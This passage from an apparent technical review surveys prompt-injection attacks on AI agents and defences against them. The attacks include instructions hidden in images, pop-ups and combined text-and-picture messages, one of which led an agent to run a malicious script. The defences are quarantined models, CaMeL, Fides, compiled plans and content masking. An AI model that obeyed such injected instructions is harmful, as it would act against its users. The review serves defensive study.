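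Enlarging the type from 20 to 32 pixels also added more than 25 percentage points to the rate at which Qwen replaced its answer, as did widening the page image from 704 to 1,280 pixels. A developer could use small, coarse lettering as a defence, but the model would answer ordinary questions worse. Qwen's score on them fell from 48.7 to 42.2 out of 100 at the coarsest setting.

Even at the normal setting, Qwen's score on questions that required two separate passages was only 62% as high with page images as with text. GPT-5-nano kept 89% of its text score on these questions, and the other four models kept 97% or more.

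An attacker who can try several wordings recovers much of the success lost when pages are shown as images. With up to eight attempts, the gap between text and images for added markers and changed formats largely closed for Qwen and Gemini, though not for GPT-5-nano. In the pooled attacks on Pictionary, a Gemini Flash Lite model also lost nearly all its protection once the attackers could adapt.

Words in an image sometimes work better than typed text. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) compared typed text, speech and words in the picture for pushing models towards a chosen wrong answer. On one benchmark, typed text worked best on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. Words in the picture worked best on Gemini 3.7 Flash, with a success rate of 56.7%, and on a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The words in these attacks may have served as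 evidence about the scene instead of as instructions, and a picture is a better source of that evidence than typed text.

### When the content is already a picture

Pictionary works by converting text into images, because models are more likely to obey instructions in text. Zhang and colleagues state that it offers no protection when the attacker's words are already in a screenshot, a scanned document or a photo. An attacker who supplies the image, such as a seller uploading a picture, also chooses the size, colour and position of the letters, which the developer's software controls under Pictionary.

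VPI-Bench shows that agents do obey instructions on the screen. In 71.6% of its 306 cases, the attacker's task needs access to the user's computer, for example to delete a file. The rest need only a browser. Cao and colleagues tested computer-use agents that worked from screenshots and browser agents that could also read the planted words in the page's code. The table shows how often three of the eight agents completed the attacker's task.

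| Platform | Claude Sonnet 3.7, computer-use | Claude Sonnet 3.7, browser | GPT-5, browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 31.7% | 100% | 96.5% |
| Booking.com | 36.7% | 98.3% | 84.2% |
| BBC News | 16.7% | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| Messenger | 46.2% | 16.7% | 76.7% |
| Email | 37.2% | 36.7% | 50.0% |

The first two columns use the same model, and on the three sites with pop-ups the agent that could also read the code did far worse. A gap between text and images could explain this, but so could the different sets of cases the two kinds of agent faced, or the defences built into Anthropic's software for computer use. On Messenger, the agent that could also read the code did better. The first column is better evidence that an agent working from screenshots can still follow an attacker's instructions in a large share of cases. The models date from 2025, so current agents may behave differently.

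The user's task also affected the result. On the email platform, Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 96.7% of cases when the user asked it to reply to emails, but in only 16.7% when the user asked for a summary. An instruction to send something fits naturally into a task that already involves sending. Adding a warning to the system prompt lowered the rates for some agents and platforms and raised them for others.

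More recent models are better at resisting ordinary written instructions in pictures. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (*Repeat-After-Me*, 2026) rebuilt the VPI-Bench style of attack and aimed it at exact tool calls. That version succeeded 0% of the time on Claude Opus 4.7, 9% on GPT-5.5 and 18% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their own attack, which an AI model refined over up to 1,600 queries per case, succeeded 47%, 47% and 85% of the time on the same three models, and 85% to 100% of the time on three open-weight models.

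In these trials, the attacker controlled only an image, and the user had asked an ordinary question about it. Moving the words to other parts of the image cut the attack's success rate on GPT-5.5 from 47% to 14% or less, which supports the concern about attackers who control appearance. But the researchers delivered the image as part of the user's message, and they suspect the attack would be weaker in a tool result, which models learn to trust less.

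They also tried seven simple defences, and none brought the rate close to zero on all three commercial models. The attacker had no chance to adapt to any of them. The most consistent defence gave the model a transcript of the image, with warnings before and after it not to follow it. The rates were then 21% on GPT-5.5, 6% on Claude Opus 4.7 and 5% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' result that transcripts make a command stronger, but the warnings may account for the difference.

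### An attacker with both channels

A stranger in a chat can often send text and a picture together. Chen and colleagues tested this with a simulated agent modelled on OpenClaw and connected to a public Discord channel. Its system prompt included a rule to ignore instructions in outside content. The attacker tried to overwrite one of the agent's configuration files, which OpenClaw loads as trusted instructions every time it starts.

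| Model | Text only | Text and picture |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32% | 100% |

The researchers then sent one of the pictures and a text message to a real OpenClaw agent, which downloaded and ran a malicious script. A developer who had tested only the text channel would have called GPT-5.5 safe in this agent. The experiment did not include a picture without the attacker's text, so it doesn't show how much of the increase comes from combining the picture with the text.

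An older study, *Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection* (Wang, Ying and colleagues, 2025), did test text and images separately. It covered agents built on two small open-weight models, Qwen2-VL and Phi-3.5-vision. An earlier attack that only altered the image never succeeded. The study's own attack, which combined an altered image with added text, succeeded more often than the older attacks in every setting, up to 97% of the time. In one set of tests, leaving out the altered image lowered the success rate by 6 to 28 percentage points, and leaving out the added text lowered it by 6 to 47.

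In the same study, the attacker could add words to the user's own command, which a seller or commenter normally couldn't do. One test used a small driving robot that had to obey a stop sign. A malicious command alone got the robot past the sign in 4 of 10 runs. The combined attack, which altered the sign and added computed text to the command, did so in 9 of 10. Ten runs per attack are too few to give a reliable rate, and the models are now old, but the difference is in the same direction as in the newer OpenClaw result.

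Both studies suggest that testing each channel separately and taking the worse result is a poor measure of an agent's total risk. They also suggest that Pictionary can give only limited help to an agent that accepts strangers' pictures, since it would change the form of the attacker's text but leave the attacker's picture unchanged.

### Signs that an agent must heed

A model driving a car should obey a sign that says "Road closed", although in the cases so far, the less a model obeyed the words in a picture, the better. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, studied agents that have to follow some signs and ignore others. An agent can't tell which to follow from the wording alone. "Turn right" is helpful on a sign directing traffic around a roadblock, irrelevant on an advertisement for a car park, and dangerous on a sign someone has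 placed near a cliff.

The researchers gave seven models a user's request and an image containing a helpful or misleading message, in tasks that involved editing photos or handling household objects. Most models could read the messages well but did not always respond sensibly. In the photo-editing tests, GPT-5 was safe from misleading messages because it rarely acted on any message in an image. It acted on none of the misleading messages and only 3.7% of the helpful ones, while GPT-4o acted on 8.0% of the misleading messages and 65.0% of the helpful ones.

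A filter that removed every instruction from the image had a worse version of the same fault. On GPT-4o, it stopped all the helpful messages as well as all the misleading ones.

Chang and colleagues proposed dividing the work into three model calls. The first transcribes any words or symbols in the image. The second compares them with the user's request and uses rules for the setting to classify them as helpful or misleading. The third plans the action. The table gives the share of misleading messages that changed the agent's plan, then the share of helpful messages that did.

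| Model | No defence | Transcription only | Judgement only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% / 65.0% | 2.4% / 70.7% | 1.8% / 97.0% | 0.7% / 99.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0% / 3.7% | 3.5% / 21.3% | 2.9% / 66.0% | 0% / 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% / 45.3% | 36.0% / 52.0% | 0.4% / 0.1% | 0.7% / 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% / 9.3% | 29.1% / 28.3% | 0% / 0% | 3.3% / 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 1.5% / 2.0% | 5.8% / 1.7% | 3.1% / 70.7% | 0.7% / 90.0% |
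| InternVL3 8B | 3.0% / 5.0% | 6.0% / 0.1% | 6.0% / 4.0% | 2.3% / 91.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL 7B | 0% / 3.0% | 4.0% / 1.7% | 2.0% / 1.7% | 0% / 38.0% |

Transcribing the words in the image, without any further step, made six of the seven models more likely to act on misleading messages, which fits what Liu and colleagues found. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate rose from 5.5% to 36.0%. Adding the judgement step lowered it to 0.7%, while the agent acted on every helpful message. The full system acted on at least 90% of the helpful messages on every model except DeepSeek-VL.

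The test made the judge's job fairly easy because the helpful messages for photo editing came in only two kinds, a copyright warning and a request not to edit the picture, and the researchers had written the judge's rules for that setting. Computed perturbations were much harder to handle. They still achieved the attacker's goal in 34% to 56% of cases on Qwen2.5-VL, although compressing the image first cut this to 8% or less in a separate test. Three model calls may also be too slow for a moving car.

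The design is also vulnerable to the judge's mistakes, because once the judge labels a message as helpful, the planning model drops the user's request and acts on the message alone. A false "Road closed" sign looks like a message that the judge should accept, and anyone could print one and put it up. A similar attack on a shopping agent could use a product photo with a notice that the item is unsafe and that buyers should choose another model from the same seller.

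## Can an agent plan its actions without seeing untrusted content?

Detectors and warnings often fail against attackers who adapt to them. Zhang and colleagues showed this with pop-ups aimed at web agents, and Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) showed it for 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Some designers have therefore looked for guarantees that hold whatever the attacker writes. One way to get such a guarantee is to keep untrusted content out of the planner's input.

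### Two models and a controller

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing an assistant's work between two language models. One, the planner, takes the user's request and can use tools. The other, the quarantined model, reads untrusted content but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, runs the tools and passes material between the models.

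Suppose the user asks for a summary of their latest email:

1. The planner asks for the email. The controller fetches it, stores it under the name VAR1 and tells the planner only that name.
2. The planner asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores its answer as VAR2.
3. The planner asks the controller to display VAR2, and the summary appears on the user's screen.

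If the email contains an instruction to delete the inbox, the quarantined model may try to obey it but has no tool for deleting anything, and the planner, which could delete the inbox, never receives the instruction. Willison's one exception is that the controller may pass an answer from a fixed list, such as "urgent" or "not urgent", to the planner, because an attacker cannot fit an instruction into it.

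Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". A single programming mistake could leak untrusted text to the planner, and an attacker could still persuade the user to paste it in.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later found another weakness. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) illustrates it with a user who asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, so an attacker who can write in the notes can make it return a different one. The assistant then follows the steps the user asked for, but sends the document to the attacker.

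This attack changes the values that pass into actions and conditions (the data flow) without changing which actions can run, in what order or under what conditions (the control flow). Willison's two models protect only the control flow.

### CaMeL and Fides

DeepMind's CaMeL protects both the agent's plan and the data it handles. Before any tool runs, its planner turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter then runs the program and attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the tags record where a value came from and who may read it. An address extracted from an email is therefore as untrusted as the email. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy, which might allow messages to known contacts but require the user's approval for a new address.

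*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was much more secure on AgentDojo than three simpler defences, including filtering the available tools, and completed modestly fewer tasks. But somebody has to write and maintain the policies. Willison also worries that users who receive too many approval requests will start approving everything.

Microsoft's Fides, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe, doesn't write the whole plan first. Its planner chooses one action at a time, and the software labels all data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U). Combining data follows the rule

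T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U,

so one untrusted email makes the planner's whole input untrusted. A policy can then block risky actions, such as sending mail to an outside address. To keep those actions available, Fides stores untrusted results in variables that the planner cannot read, as in Willison's design. A quarantined model can answer questions about them, but only in a fixed format.

A second label lists who may read each piece of data. If Ana and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Carla may read another, a summary of both may go only to Ben, because only he is on both lists.

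Fides stopped every attack in AgentDojo when it used suitable policies. Without them, every planner tested, including Fides, was vulnerable to some attacks, so hiding the data alone was not enough. With policies enforced, Fides with GPT-4o completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic planner, which was blocked from taking risky actions more often. With policies off, the extra machinery reduced the number of completed tasks by 6.3%.

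Some tasks suit these designs better than others. Let S(d) be the set of action sequences that complete a task when the agent's tools return data d. Costa and colleagues call the task data independent if at least one sequence works for all possible data:

⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over every d.

An agent can plan "Mark all my email as read" without seeing untrusted content. If the task is to buy the cheapest reading glasses, the right item depends on prices the planner hasn't seen, but the planner can still write "choose the item with the lowest price" in advance. "Do everything on my to-do list" is much harder to plan this way, since the list determines which actions the agent needs.

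### Why screens are harder than tools

The AgentDojo tools have names such as "send email", so a planner can identify what each one does before reading any data. An agent that works from screenshots mostly clicks at coordinates. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026) points out that a click at the same position can open a product, submit a purchase or delete an item, depending on the page. A planner that cannot see the page therefore cannot determine where to click or what the click will do.

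The same problem makes policies hard to write. A rule can forbid sending email to strangers, but a rule against clicking at position (412, 305) would make no sense without a screenshot.

A screen can also change in ways the planner can't predict exactly. A cookie notice may cover the page, the browser may be closed, or the search box may be somewhere unexpected. Ordinary agents handle this by looking at the screen before every action, but this also lets an attacker's text reach their planners.

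Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that a planner can often anticipate enough of these situations without seeing untrusted content. They adapted CaMeL to desktop software as CaMeL-NOVA ("Navigating via Observation, Verification, and Action").

### How CaMeL-NOVA works

The planner receives the user's request, a list of functions and general advice about using a computer. It writes the complete program, including what to do if something goes wrong, before any model sees the screen. The interpreter then runs the program, which repeats three kinds of step:

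1. **Observe.** A quarantined VLM describes the screenshot, or another function extracts the page's text.
2. **Verify.** A quarantined model compares that description with a situation the planner predicted, such as "a cookie notice is visible". It answers OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN, and the interpreter takes the matching branch.
3. **Act.** The quarantined VLM finds the coordinates of an element that the planner described in words. The interpreter clicks there and checks whether the screen has changed.

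Here is a simplified plan for the reading glasses, starting with the shop already open:

```
screen = describe("What is on the screen?")
if check(screen, "A cookie notice is visible") == OK:
    click(find("the button that closes the cookie notice"))

click(find("the shop's search box"))
type("reading glasses", then press Enter)

screen = describe("What do the search results show?")
if check(screen, "Results for reading glasses") != OK:
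    stop("The search did not work.")

click(find("the cheapest pair of reading glasses"))
screen = describe("What product does this page show?")
if check(screen, "A product page for reading glasses") == OK:
    click(find("the button that adds this item to the cart"))
else:
    stop("The product page did not open.")
```

Paying would take more lines of the same kind. A seller's photo might contain an instruction to email the user's address to a stranger. The quarantined model would read the instruction, which cannot add a line to the plan but could still make "find" return the wrong coordinates or "check" give the wrong answer. Foerster and colleagues call this Branch Steering.

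The difference from an ordinary agent can be written briefly. If q is the user's request and o₁, …, oₖ are the observations so far, an ordinary planner P chooses its k-th action as

aₖ = P(q, o₁, …, oₖ).

In CaMeL-NOVA, the planner runs only once and produces the plan Π = P(q). Observations help determine which line of Π runs next and with what values, but they cannot change Π.

Real plans are much longer than the example because they need so many alternatives. The table shows averages per plan.

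| | CaMeL on AgentDojo | CaMeL on OSWorld, generic instructions | CaMeL-NOVA on OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Function calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |

On AgentDojo, 79.4% of branch conditions depended only on values inside the plan, such as a counter. For CaMeL-NOVA the share was 9.4%, and about 24 of the 40 branches in an average plan depended on a quarantined model's output. The extra branches make the agent more useful but give an attacker more decisions to influence.

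The researchers also put considerable work into the planner's standing instructions. In one task, the user asked to browse a natural products database while drugs.com was open. The planner tended to go to other databases it knew from training, so the researchers told it to explore the open site first.

### How many tasks still work

Foerster and colleagues tested the design on OSWorld's desktop tasks. They first ran agents without the defence, allowing 15 steps per task. UI-TARS, an open model with 7 billion parameters, solved 60 tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109. The researchers then gave those same tasks to the defended versions, in which UI-TARS or Claude served as the quarantined VLM.

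| Tasks and defended agent | Solved in one attempt | Within three | Within five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 UI-TARS tasks, CaMeL with generic instructions | 4 (6.7%) | 11 (18.3%) | Not tested |
| 60 UI-TARS tasks, CaMeL-NOVA | 25 (41.7%) | 35 (58.3%) | 39 (65.0%) |
| 109 Claude tasks, CaMeL-NOVA | 31 (28.4%) | 57 (52.3%) | 62 (56.9%) |

The new planning method more than tripled the number of tasks solved within three attempts. However, the researchers developed it by studying successful plans on OSWorld itself, so the gain could be smaller on unfamiliar software.

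The paper claims that the design retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance because the defended agent solved 62 of the 109 tasks that undefended Claude had solved. But the defended agent had five attempts at each task, and Claude had one. With one attempt each, the figure is 28%. Counting the best of several attempts also assumes that someone can recognise the successful one and undo the others, such as the extra orders a shopping agent might place over five attempts.

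Two features of the comparison affect the 57% in opposite directions. With the 15-step limit, the undefended Claude solved only 37.7% of all OSWorld tasks, compared with a published 58.1% at 50 steps, so the defended agent was measured against a weaker baseline. But the test included only the 109 tasks that the undefended agent had solved. Tasks that only the defended agent could solve did not count, and a second run of the undefended agent would probably have missed some of the 109 as well.

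The choice of quarantined VLM made little difference on the 60 UI-TARS tasks. Within five attempts, the agent solved 39 tasks with UI-TARS, 40 with OpenCUA-32B and 41 with Claude. The researchers conclude that the planner matters most, but the weakest of these VLMs had solved all 60 tasks by itself, so a better one had little room to help.

They also compared nine planners on 17 tasks. Within five attempts, GPT-5 solved 12, Grok-4 solved 10, and the others solved between four and six. GPT-5's lead came from later attempts, since it solved only three tasks in a single attempt, while Grok-4 and Gemini 3 Pro solved five each. Retrying rarely helped Gemini 3 Pro because it kept writing similar plans. All these models date from 2025, and the researchers expect better planners to raise the scores without changes to the design.

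Writing the whole plan once also limits token use. On the same 17 tasks, CaMeL-NOVA used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. A version of Fides with the same planning method used 29.6 times as many, because it resent the full history to the planner at every step. The extra tokens gave the Fides version no clear advantage on the 60 UI-TARS tasks, where it solved 33.3% in one attempt and 66.7% within five.

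The defended runs allowed up to five attempts per task, so neither ratio measures the overhead of a single attempt. The 1.88 ratio also doesn't show the shift toward output tokens, which providers charge more for. These rose from about 13,000 to 456,000 because the plans are so long. The CaMeL-NOVA runs cost $5.40, including $3.90 for the planner, and the Fides runs cost $76.07.

### Do small models really improve?

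Foerster and colleagues also report that the defence improves the performance of small open models by up to 19%, which would be a surprising effect of restricting what an agent's planner can see.

The 19% is a relative improvement: UI-TARS scored 24.4% on all of OSWorld by itself and 29.0% inside CaMeL-NOVA (29.0 / 24.4 ≈ 1.19). Both scores include 30 tasks that OSWorld cannot check automatically and counts as successes by default, so leaving them out gives a cleaner comparison.

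| Tasks counted | Undefended, one attempt | CaMeL-NOVA, one attempt | CaMeL-NOVA, within three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 339 automatically scored tasks | 60 (17.7%) | 51 (15.0%) | 77 (22.7%) |
| All 369, with 30 default successes | 90 (24.4%) | 81 (22.0%) | 107 (29.0%) |

The default successes don't explain the gain, because the relative improvement within three attempts is larger without them, at 77 / 60 ≈ 1.28. The 22.7% in the first row isn't comparable with the 24.4% in the second, because only the second includes the 30 default successes.

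The defended agent's gain comes from its extra attempts. With one attempt each, the defended agent solved 51 tasks and the undefended one 60, a loss of 15%. UI-TARS also worked alone in the undefended test, while CaMeL-NOVA added a much stronger model as a separate planner, which was GPT-5 in the cost tests. An undefended agent with the same planner and three attempts might have done better still. The results support only the claim that a small model can keep most of its ability under this defence if a strong model plans for it.

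### Planning with a website's functions

Piet and colleagues propose avoiding clicks at coordinates altogether. For each website, a developer would prepare a list of functions with documented effects and fixed types of input and output. The planner would write its program with these functions, and the reading glasses would need only a few lines:

```
items = search_products("reading glasses")
available = the items that are in stock
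cheapest = the available item with the lowest price
add_to_cart(cheapest)
```

No model runs while this program does, so no text or image from the seller can reach a model. The program might still pick a cleaning cloth whose name includes "reading glasses". To prevent this, the planner could have a quarantined model check each name. The seller could then influence which item the program picks, but could not add new actions.

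To estimate how often this would work, six annotators examined 860 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark with working copies of a shop, a forum and other sites. They judged that 81% needed only ordinary code and that 19% also needed a quarantined model. None needed a new plan after the agent had read the site. The annotators did not run an agent, and they assumed every website had a complete set of functions.

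The programming interfaces of real websites are far from complete. The forum's own interface covered only 33% of its tasks. Developers can fill the gaps with scripts that operate the page in a browser, but a change to the page can break the script. Someone therefore has to maintain the functions for every site, whereas an ordinary agent reads the changed page.

Building the functions also creates a new entry point. If a developer asks a model to explore the live site and write the functions, an instruction in a customer review could lead the model to write one that secretly sends data elsewhere. Every later task that used that function would be at risk, even though its planner had read nothing untrusted. Piet and colleagues recommend writing the functions by hand or checking the generated code before use.

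### A working version

In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built such an agent, Baya, for four WebArena sites. They prepared the functions by hand. A coding agent without access to the website writes a program for each task and tests it on made-up responses. A separate process then runs the program on the real site.

If the program fails, the planner may revise it up to three times using the error message. That message could also be an entry point, for example if it repeated a product name in which a seller had written instructions. Baya therefore passes on only messages that the trusted functions generate, such as "invalid filter field", without any content from the site. The guarantee depends on every function following this rule.

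Across 581 tasks and three models, Baya completed 77.8%. Agents that chose each action after reading the latest page completed 55.1% with a browser alone and 66.7% when they could also use the site's functions. The advantage depended on the model and the site. With GPT-5.6 Luna, Baya beat the better of these agents by only 2.4 percentage points overall and did worse on both shopping sites. Reordering an item takes one click on the shop's order page, but Baya's program had to find the old order, create a cart, fill in the addresses and submit a new order.

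Chow and colleagues tested 84 attacks from WASP, a benchmark of prompt injections, on two of the sites. Baya had a 0% attack success rate, compared with 25.5% for the browser agent and 16.2% for the one with both. These rates count an attack as successful if the agent took any step towards the attacker's goal. Few attacks were completed even without the defence. The completion rate was 5.6% in one of the twelve combinations of ordinary agent, model and site, and zero in the other eleven. The test is therefore better evidence that untrusted text didn't influence Baya's actions than that Baya prevented much damage.

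Baya also completed fewer of the users' own tasks in some of these tests. On the forum with Claude Sonnet 4.6, it finished 61.1% of them, while the ordinary agent with both kinds of access finished 91.7%. Neither agent took any step towards an attacker's goal in that test.

Only 11 of 627 programs (1.8%) used a quarantined model while running, far below the 19% that the annotators' labels suggest. The two sets of tasks differ, and about a sixth of the programs used a simpler text-matching tool that allows small differences in wording. That tool can miss the same idea expressed in different words. For example, a search for reviews saying that a headphone's ear cups are too small would fail if the reviewer wrote that they pinched.

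On GitLab, a code-hosting site, Baya completed 92.9% of ordinary tasks, against 75.3% for an agent that hides untrusted parts of the page. Neither took a step towards the attacker's goal in 48 attacks. Baya averaged 327 seconds and $0.70 per task, compared with 60 seconds and $0.16 for the browser agent and 87 seconds and $0.34 for the agent with both kinds of access. Reusing programs for common tasks could lower Baya's cost, but these figures exclude the work of building and maintaining the functions.

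Fixed programs also cope badly with small surprises. Piet and colleagues give the example of a user who types "furnture". A program may search for that exact word and stop when it finds nothing, while an ordinary agent would notice the error and try again. Handing the task to an ordinary agent after such a failure would let untrusted content reach the planner again. Piet and colleagues suggest stopping to ask the user, or continuing only with the user's consent and with reduced powers, such as permission to read pages but not to buy anything.

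## Can untrusted parts of a page be hidden while the rest stays visible?

A planner that never sees the page has to predict every cookie notice and failed search before it starts. But much of a web page is harmless. On a reputable shop's site, the menus, buttons and error messages come from the shop itself, so a planner could look at them on every turn if something first removed what strangers had written. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (July 2026) describes a way to do this for agents that work from screenshots of web pages.

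### How the masking works

The method has five steps:

1. The site's owner labels every page element that contains untrusted content and gives it a readable name, such as "review".
2. When the page loads, a script hides each labelled element and puts a placeholder in its position. The placeholder shows only the name and a number, such as "review:2". The script also masks elements that appear later, such as reviews that load as the agent scrolls.
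3. The agent's software takes a screenshot of the masked page, and the planner uses it to choose an action.
4. If the planner needs information from a hidden element, it sends a question about that element to a quarantined model, as in Willison's two-model design. It also states what type of answer it wants.
5. The quarantined model reads the element and answers. The software passes the answer to the planner only if it has the right type.

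The planner can request a yes or no, a whole number, a decimal number, a date or a choice from a fixed list. It must set a minimum and maximum for any number, and write the options for any list itself, up to ten. The quarantined model also generates a few sentences of reasoning, which the software does not pass on.

Without limits on the questions, a planner could reconstruct hidden text by asking for its first letter, then its second, and so on. The planner's standing instructions forbid this, and the software makes it harder by limiting each question to ten options, too few to cover the alphabet, and allowing at most five questions about each element during a task.

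With q again standing for the user's request, the planner P chooses its k-th action as

aₖ = P(q, m(o₁), …, m(oₖ), r₁, …, rⱼ),

where m(o) is an observation with placeholders in it and r₁, …, rⱼ are the typed answers so far. A stranger's text or image never appears among these inputs, however cleverly the stranger designs it. The planner still runs on every turn, so unlike the planner in CaMeL-NOVA, it can deal with a cookie notice it did not expect.

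### A masked marketplace page

Suppose the marketplace that sells the reading glasses has labelled its product pages. The planner might then see and ask the following.

| Part of the page | What the planner sees | A question it could ask | Type of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menus, search box and "Add to cart" button | The original | None needed | – |
| Seller's product name | "product-name:0" | Is this a pair of reading glasses? | Yes or no |
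| Seller's price | "price:0" | What is the price in dollars, from 0 to 500? | Decimal number |
| Seller's description | "description:0" | Is the lens strength +1.0, +1.5, +2.0 or something else? | Fixed list |
| Delivery estimate from the seller | "delivery:0" | When will the item arrive? | Date |
| Customer reviews | "review:0", "review:1" and so on | Does this reviewer say the glasses broke? | Yes or no |
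| Advertisement | "advertisement:0" | None needed | – |

After comparing the prices of several listings in this way, the planner opens the cheapest one and clicks the marketplace's own "Add to cart" button. It can also click a placeholder that covers a link, which opens the link without revealing the hidden text.

Suppose one review contains an instruction to email the user's address to a stranger. The planner receives only the identifier "review:4". If the planner queries the quarantined model about whether the reviewer's glasses broke, the instruction may influence that model, but the model can return only a yes or a no, which may be false.

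The seller's photo is a harder case. In the version the researchers tested, the quarantined model receives an element's visible text and details such as its tag and class name, but they describe no way to send it a picture. This keeps a perturbed photo away from both models, but an agent that has to buy red glasses could not identify them if the colour appeared only in the photo.

### What the guarantee depends on

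The guarantee holds only if the site owner is honest, every untrusted element is correctly labeled, and attackers cannot run code in the page.

To support the first assumption, the researchers point out that half of all internet traffic goes to 3,000 domains, most of which belong to established organisations. They suggest that the browser or the user keep a list of trusted sites and rely on weaker defences elsewhere. Site operators wrote most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found, but they did not limit their search to the most popular sites. Masking therefore suits a task on a well-known marketplace much better than research across unfamiliar websites.

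Labelling takes some work because the owner has to label anything they cannot vouch for, even content the site itself fetched, such as hotel listings from a partner company. The researchers labelled GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit by hand, using 15 to 30 CSS selectors per site. A CSS selector is a pattern that picks out page elements by features such as their tag or class name, so one selector can cover every review on a site. Some sites may need many more selectors, as the owner's side of Choudhary and colleagues' test shop did.

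The last assumption excludes cross-site scripting, in which an attacker runs their own code in someone else's page. Such code could remove the labels or write text outside the labelled elements. An advertiser's script could do the same without exploiting any flaw, because the site loads it on purpose. A label on the advertising space might not cover what the script adds elsewhere, such as the "Buy Now" button that Iqbal recorded. A site owner could reduce this risk by putting each advertisement in an iframe, which displays a page from another address inside the current one, and labelling the whole iframe.

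### Tests on ten built sites and GitLab

The researchers built ten websites, including a bank, a shop, an email service and a job board, and wrote ten tasks for each. Half of the 100 tasks needed only trusted content, such as sorting products by name. The other half needed information from a masked element, such as the number of votes for a forum post. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as the planner, and always used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the quarantined model.

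All three planners completed about as many tasks with masking as without it, including tasks that needed masked content. The median cost per task was 1.05 to 1.84 times the undefended cost, and it rose more when the planner had to ask questions. About 15% of tasks became cheaper. The researchers attribute this to a less cluttered page, which made the planner more likely, for example, to use a filter than to scroll through a long list.

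These sites suited the method because the researchers had labelled every element while building them. GitLab was a harder test because its developers had not designed it for masking. The researchers added labels to its pages and ran 41 types of task from WebArena. The agents completed most of them, but four types needed free text from masked elements, such as the name or email address of a project's most active contributor. A planner can't learn an unknown name from a number, a date or a choice among options it wrote itself.

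In these cases the planner can declare the task unsolvable, and the quarantined model may then return free text if the user approves it. The user sees the question, the hidden content and the proposed answer, and can also reject or edit the answer. With this option, the agents completed as many GitLab tasks as they did without masking.

However, the option relies on the user's judgement instead of a technical guarantee. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, cite earlier research in which people often missed warnings and became less careful after repeated permission requests. The masking study reports no test of whether users would notice an injection in the text they approve. It also suggests, but does not test, having the software reveal the hidden element and then restrict what the agent does, for example by preventing it from leaving the page.

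### Attacks on the masked GitLab

The researchers then attacked an agent on GitLab that used Claude Sonnet 4 as its planner. They used the 12 attacker goals from WASP, which include deleting a project and adding the attacker's login key to the user's account. The original attacks no longer worked on recent models, so the researchers made them stronger. They changed the user's task so that the agent had to read the issue containing the injection, gave the issues less suspicious titles, and had an AI model rewrite attacks that failed.

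| Defence | Attack success rate | User's tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 97% |
| WASP's defensive prompt | 8% | 100% |
| Masking | 0% | 100% |
| Masking, with one element wrongly labelled as trusted | 6% | Not reported |

Twelve goals are too few to show that an attack success rate is close to zero. A defence that let through 10% of attacks would still have about a 28% chance (0.9¹²) of stopping all 12 in a single run. The better evidence for masking is its design, which kept the injected text out of the planner's input altogether.

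In the last row, the planner could read the injected text because the researchers had left the issue's description unmasked. The attack success rate was 6%, still lower than for the undefended agent, perhaps because the planner's instructions still warned about malicious content. With margins of error of 5 to 8 percentage points, that rate is indistinguishable from the 8% for the defensive prompt, so one wrong label left the agent with roughly the protection of a warning instead of a guarantee.

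### Labelling a page without reading it

Few sites have such labels today, so the researchers tested whether a language model could supply them. Simply showing the page to the model would create a new entry point, because a review could contain an instruction to label it as trusted. The researchers avoid this by removing the content first:

1. Software loads the page and replaces each piece of text with its length, so that a 79-character title becomes "[text:length:79]". It also replaces image descriptions, file names and user-written parts of links, and deletes scripts and styles.
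2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 receives the remaining structure, which consists mainly of tags, class names and the way elements sit inside one another. It also receives a short description of the site.
3. The model writes CSS selectors for the elements that are likely to contain untrusted content. A class name such as "post-content" is a strong clue.
4. The software asks the model two more times for anything it missed.

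A few of an attacker's words might still reach the labelling model, because some sites turn user-written headings into element IDs and the published steps do not include removing IDs.

The researchers compared the model's selectors with their own labels on three sites. They grouped elements by tag and class, so all the review texts on a site might form one group. They counted the groups that the model masked correctly, masked unnecessarily or missed, and reported each count as a share of the three combined.

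For security, the more useful number is the share of truly untrusted groups that the model missed:

missed / (correctly masked + missed).

On Booking.com, this is 5.8 / (78.4 + 5.8) ≈ 6.9%.

| Site | Correctly masked | Unnecessarily masked | Missed | Share of untrusted groups missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
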